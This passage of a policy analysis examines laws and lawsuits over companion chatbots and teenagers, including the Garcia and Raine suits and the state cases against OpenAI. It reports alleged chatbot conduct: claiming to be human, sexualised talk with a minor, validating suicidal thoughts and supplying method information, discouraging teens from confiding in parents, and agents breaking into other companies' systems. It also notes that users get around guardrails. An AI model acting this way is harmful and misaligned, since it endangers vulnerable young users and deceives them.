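Defaults can have a strong effect even when users are free to change them. The UK government cites an Ofcom experiment on a mock social media platform in which 95% of adults, 16-to-17-year-olds and 13-to-15-year-olds still had their default safety settings on at the end. But because the platform wasn't real, participants had nothing to lose by keeping those settings. A lonely teenager who wants a chatbot companion has a strong reason to change them, so defaults may work best on children who were never very interested in one.

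### Breaks and reminders borrowed from social media

Many of these duties resemble remedies for social media and may not suit chatbots. In the UK consultation, respondents to the full survey most often picked infinite scroll (81%), personalised recommendations (78%) and autoplay (70%) as persuasive features. These features supply new material without any effort from the user. A chatbot normally waits for the user to write, and holds their attention by agreeing, remembering and asking another question. New York's list and China's ban on excessive indulgence address these behaviours directly, but a break does not change them.

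The trial that the UK government cited in support of its overnight limits tested restrictions on social media apps, not chatbots. About 300 teenagers aged 13 to 17 spent four weeks under one of four conditions: a limit of 15 minutes a day on each social media app, no social media apps, an overnight curfew, or no restriction. Those with restrictions generally reported better sleep and concentration, but some felt isolated from friends or afraid of missing out, and some tried to get round the rules. The curfew disrupted their social lives least but hardly changed how much they used social media during the day.

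The results may not apply to chatbots. Most teenagers would probably lose less by taking a break from a chatbot than from social media, because they wouldn't miss what classmates are saying. Teenagers with no friends could lose more. The trial also relied on families' own reports, and it tested four-week restrictions rather than short pauses in a conversation.

The planned overnight curfew for 16- and 17-year-olds also applies only to social media. A 16-year-old who can't open Instagram at one in the morning may open a chatbot instead. If the government is worried about late-night use, it has left out a service that replies at any hour.

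Reminders triggered by long sessions will reach very few people. By OpenAI's figures, more than 98% of teenagers on ChatGPT would never see California's three-hour reminder. Those who see it may be the ones who need it most, but a boy who talks about suicide for 40 minutes every night would not get it. China's two-hour reminder would reach somewhat more users, and it applies to adults too.

Telling people that a chatbot is AI helps only if they thought it was human. Many of the people on Rednote who mourned their personas had built them, so they already knew. Disclosure matters more for someone like Wongbandue, though banning chatbots from claiming to be human would probably protect such a person better than a label.

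SB 243 has been in force for less than a year, and nobody appears to have measured whether it has made users safer. Because states' rules start on different dates, researchers could study the effect of New York's law by comparing teenagers there with those in neighbouring states before and after it takes effect on 1 January 2027. They would need companies to give them usage figures by state, and they would need to survey the same teenagers twice. They have only a few weeks left to collect the first round of data.

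### What isolated teenagers could lose

A ban can remove help as well as harm. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a June 2026 RAND study in which 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Just Security cites what appears to be the same study and reports that 91.7% of the young people who had sought mental health advice from chatbots found it helpful. Finding advice helpful doesn't show that it improved their mental health, but legislators should still hesitate before removing something that so many young people value.

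Under New York's law, a chatbot can still reply when a sad teenager describes her problems, explain what anxiety is and suggest someone to call. It can't claim to be her friend, recall last week's conversation about her parents' divorce or say that it cares about her. That is probably a reasonable trade-off for most teenagers. The loss would be much greater for a girl who talks to a chatbot because she has nobody else, and the law provides nothing to make up for it.

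The danger is greatest if companies find it cheaper to shut teenagers out than to build a safer version, as the big Chinese platforms did with their personas for adults. Character.AI has already ended open-ended chat for under-18s in Australia. A government could reduce this risk by publishing examples of acceptable conversations, so that companies know their chatbots can ask a child about a bad day without breaking the law. Regulators could also require companies that close a service to children to warn them early and direct them to a person they can talk to.

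## How the rules are enforced, and by which level of government

From January 2027, New York's attorney general can sue a company whose chatbot breaks the state's new law. Levy says penalties could include damages, shutting down the chatbot and destroying data. Most laws written for chatbots are just as new, so there has been little time to enforce them. Regulators, state attorneys general and families have mainly used older laws on privacy, consumer protection and defective products.

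These cases have produced many allegations but few findings. A complaint gives one side's account, and a judge who lets the case proceed has not decided that the account is true.

| Route | What it must show | What it can obtain | Main results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | The company breached a specific duty | Fines and orders to change the service | Italy fined Replika's maker; Ofcom had not decided its case against X |
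| State attorneys general | The company misled consumers or endangered the public | Penalties, damages and court-ordered changes | Nine state suits against OpenAI, none decided |
| Families | A defect or carelessness helped cause an injury | Compensation and access to company records | Garcia settled; Raine undecided |

### Regulators' fines and investigations

Italy's data protection authority imposed one of the first large penalties on a companion chatbot company. In February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in April 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data, had given users inadequate privacy information and had not checked ages, although the company said minors could not use the service. Luka added age checks after the 2023 order, but the authority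 found faults in them.

The Italian case changed who could sign up for Replika more than how the chatbot replied. Replika still did badly when Singapore's media regulator tested it with simulated users in crisis in mid-2026. The version available in Italy may differ, but a penalty under privacy law gives a company little reason to improve its chatbot's replies to a suicidal user.

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases, it can also ask a court to make other businesses withdraw payment services or block access from the UK. In an early case against an AI service, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudification site, £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check that visitors were adults and £5,000 for failing to answer an information order. The company blocked UK visitors but left the site open to everyone else.

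The case against X over the Grok images could bring a much larger fine, but Ofcom had reached no decision by October 2026. X first restricted Grok four days before Ofcom opened the case, so the restriction was probably due more to public anger than to the regulator. The clearest change X made during the investigation was to fix its age checks for pornography.

### The Garcia case against Character.AI

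Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, started using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. She alleged that he became addicted to the app within a couple of months, that characters based on *Game of Thrones* had romantic and sexualised conversations with him, and that in their last exchange one of them urged him to "come home".

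The complaint also describes a therapist who diagnosed Garcia's son with anxiety and a mood disorder and, unaware of the chatbot, blamed social media. At a trial, Garcia could have used this to argue that the chatbot was the hidden cause, and the company could have used it to argue that her son's difficulties had other sources.

Garcia argued mainly that the app was a defective product. Its characters stammered, appeared to type and sometimes insisted they were real people. Until August 2024, the app was rated suitable for 12-year-olds. The defendants replied that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred all her claims, because users have a right to receive the chatbot's words.

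Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on these arguments in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. But she found that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech, and she was not prepared to hold that they were "at this stage". Courthouse News reported that she had said the company's language models are not speech, but her order left that question open.

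Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Conway held Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check is a defect in the app. A chatbot's reply telling a girl that her suicidal thoughts can stay between them is harder to classify, because it expresses something, but the company may have made it more likely by training the chatbot to be agreeable. Lawyers for families will try to describe harmful replies as results of design, and companies will describe them as speech.

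Conway also let the claims against Google proceed. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the chatbot, supplied the computing power it needed to run, and known from its own researchers that such models were dangerous. If courts accept this theory, a large company could be liable for a chatbot it didn't sell.

Character.AI asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE, a free-speech group that supported the request, argues on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, that people's expression remains protected whatever tool they use to create it, including AI. The case ended before a higher court could rule on the question. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this and several other families' suits. Fortune (2026) reported that they did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed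 Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Nobody appears to have reopened it.

Garcia obtained a settlement and an influential early ruling, but no court found that the chatbot caused her son's death. The ruling does not bind courts in other states. Character.AI is also in bankruptcy, which normally pauses private lawsuits and leaves later claimants to seek payment alongside the company's other creditors.

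### The Raine case against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the parents allege that he used ChatGPT as an outlet for his distress, and that it validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him technical information about methods. They argue that the lack of effective safeguards was a design defect and that OpenAI could have foreseen the result.

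In a court filing that November, OpenAI denied causing his death. It argued that he had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its rules by getting around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if true, these claims may not settle the case. Under California law, a defect need only be a substantial factor in causing a harm, so a person's earlier difficulties don't automatically excuse a company. A chatbot can also recommend a helpline many times and still write something dangerous in between, as tests of other chatbots have found.

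The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service affects what the family must prove. In a strict product liability claim, they must show that the product was defective and harmed their son, but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI says ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside that law and leave the family relying mainly on negligence, where they would have to prove carelessness. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have typically treated software as a service, so OpenAI's argument has some precedent.

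Raine is now part of a much larger group of cases. At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered 13 suits against OpenAI to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026), though National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) counts 12. One judge handles the shared questions before trial, so the families don't have to argue separately over the same company records. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December.

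In one of the newest lawsuits, from Lebanon, Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor to his 15-year-old son, Mathias, and romanticised death in the weeks before the boy died in April 2026. Habib told KQED, for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, that these conversations had made his son believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer. The family's only dealings with OpenAI in Lebanon were through the app, so a Californian court may be their best chance of seeing the company's records.

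No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raines sued and introduced them that September. In October 2025, with Garcia's case still pending, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s. The lawsuits probably contributed to both decisions, but the FTC's information orders and parents' testimony to the Senate came at about the same time. Because the Garcia settlement is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether it requires any further changes.

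A private suit can occasionally produce an order within days. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that she was in danger from her ex-boyfriend, who had recently left a mental health facility. She alleged that he would use ChatGPT again to plan threats and violence. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a further hearing and to give her lawyers his chat logs. OpenAI had suspended the account before she sued, so the order mainly kept the company from restoring it.

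### Eight states against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. A coalition of state attorneys general was also investigating the company that month, and OpenAI said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in its own state court. The eight complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), and the states share the same lawyers.

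The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They allege that it promised parents and other users a safe product while ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some people harm themselves or others. They also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. They add a claim of public nuisance, which lets a government sue over conduct that endangers residents' health, according to *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

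The complaints cite individual incidents, warnings from whistleblowers and guardrails that users can easily get around. They contrast OpenAI's safety claims with its conduct, such as its failure to keep a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also challenge the company's claim that its app was suitable for children of 12 or 13. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, the authorities or friends.

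This approach avoids some of the difficulty the families face, because a state can argue that a safety claim was misleading without proving that a chatbot caused a particular death. But the state must still show that OpenAI's statements would mislead people, and a general promise to take safety seriously may be too vague. A specific promise, such as one to alert parents, is easier to test.

OpenAI has so far replied mainly through statements to the press. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that the company pointed to its safeguards for teenagers, its break reminders and its rule that under-18s need a parent's permission. The company also repeated its figures on how briefly the average teenager uses ChatGPT and how many use it for learning. It said that no system can be perfect and that it wants policies for the whole industry, "not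 just one company". The figures describe typical users, but the states' complaints concern a minority. The request for industry-wide rules is more persuasive, since a judgment against OpenAI would not bind Character.AI or xAI.

The states want penalties, damages, deletion of data and court orders that change how ChatGPT works. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can show that the models are aligned with human values. They cite OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". The lawsuits therefore combine child safety and catastrophic risk, which legislators have mostly kept in separate laws. A judge may find the claims about catastrophic risk hard to decide under a consumer protection law, and they could distract from better evidence about children.

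A large settlement could change OpenAI's products without a court ruling against the company. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state over children's safety for $18 billion and agreed to add protections to Facebook and Instagram. But according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), that litigation began in 2023 with 42 attorneys general, so eight states have much less bargaining power. No change to ChatGPT can yet be credited to their suits. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens two months before those states sued, though after Florida had sued.

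### The American conflict over who decides

In Britain, Parliament and ministers make the rules and Ofcom enforces them nationwide. In the EU, national authorities such as Italy's enforce privacy law, while the European Commission supervises the largest platforms. In the United States, the federal government and the states disagree about whether states should regulate AI at all.

Most states have introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots. Levy reported in October that Congress was doing little to regulate AI while state legislatures were considering many bills. More bills are likely in 2027. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum expects that other states could copy New York's or California's approach when their legislatures reconvene.

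President Trump tried to slow the spread of state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband funding. Trump also asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws.

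The exception for child safety applies only to that draft law, and it bars the advisers from proposing to override otherwise lawful state protections for children. The order doesn't exempt those protections from the lawsuits or the funding conditions, so New York can't assume that its chatbot law is safe from a federal challenge. The exception also doesn't cover adults, so it wouldn't protect a state law written for people like Thongbue Wongbandue, the retired chef misled by a Meta persona. Only part of California's SB 243 is clearly about child safety, and the crisis procedure it requires is for users of every age.

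The White House would have more trouble stopping suits like those against OpenAI, because they rely on consumer laws that apply to all businesses. The suits also don't split along party lines, since seven of the eight attorneys general involved are Republicans, like the president.

The best argument for federal rules is that children's protection shouldn't depend on which state they live in. According to Levy, governors themselves acknowledge that Congress has wider powers to deal with AI. But the argument for federal rules is much weaker if federal law removes state protections before Congress has agreed on replacements. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid this gap, though companies would still have to follow different rules in different states.

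### The GUARD Act and the CHATBOT Act

Two Senate bills would set national rules, but neither appears to have become law by early December 2026. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, and others introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 after parents testified about their sons' deaths. It would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and regularly remind them that the chatbot is not human. Companies that knowingly or recklessly offered minors a chatbot that solicited sexual conduct or encouraged suicide would face criminal fines of up to $100,000.

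Hawley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, argue that companies have pushed chatbots on children despite the dangers and can't be trusted to police themselves. They want clear limits with penalties. The Garcia and Raine cases support them on one point, that families can sue only after the harm has happened.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, calls the bill a surveillance mandate. It objects that adults would have to show an identity document or similar proof to use a chatbot, and that the records could leak. It also argues that the definition of a companion is broad enough to cover ordinary tools such as homework helpers, and that the threat of fines would lead companies to shut teenagers out or censor useful conversations. Parents could not allow their child to use a companion even if they thought it was helping.

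The objection to checking everyone's age is strong, because New York's less intrusive law lets adults skip the check if they accept the teenagers' version. EFF's worry about shutting teenagers out is also realistic, because China's largest platforms removed personas that the law still allowed for adults. But these objections aren't reasons to allow the riskiest products, and a narrower bill could ban companions that encourage self-harm without blocking homework help.

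The CHATBOT Act, which Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz introduced in 2026, would instead let children use chatbots through family accounts that their parents manage. Its sponsors want parents to decide what suits their child, so a teenager who benefits from a chatbot could keep using it. EFF's privacy objection would still apply to some extent, because companies would have to learn which users are children and who their parents are. The bill would also do least for children whose parents are absent or uninterested, or whose parents are the reason they confide in a chatbot.
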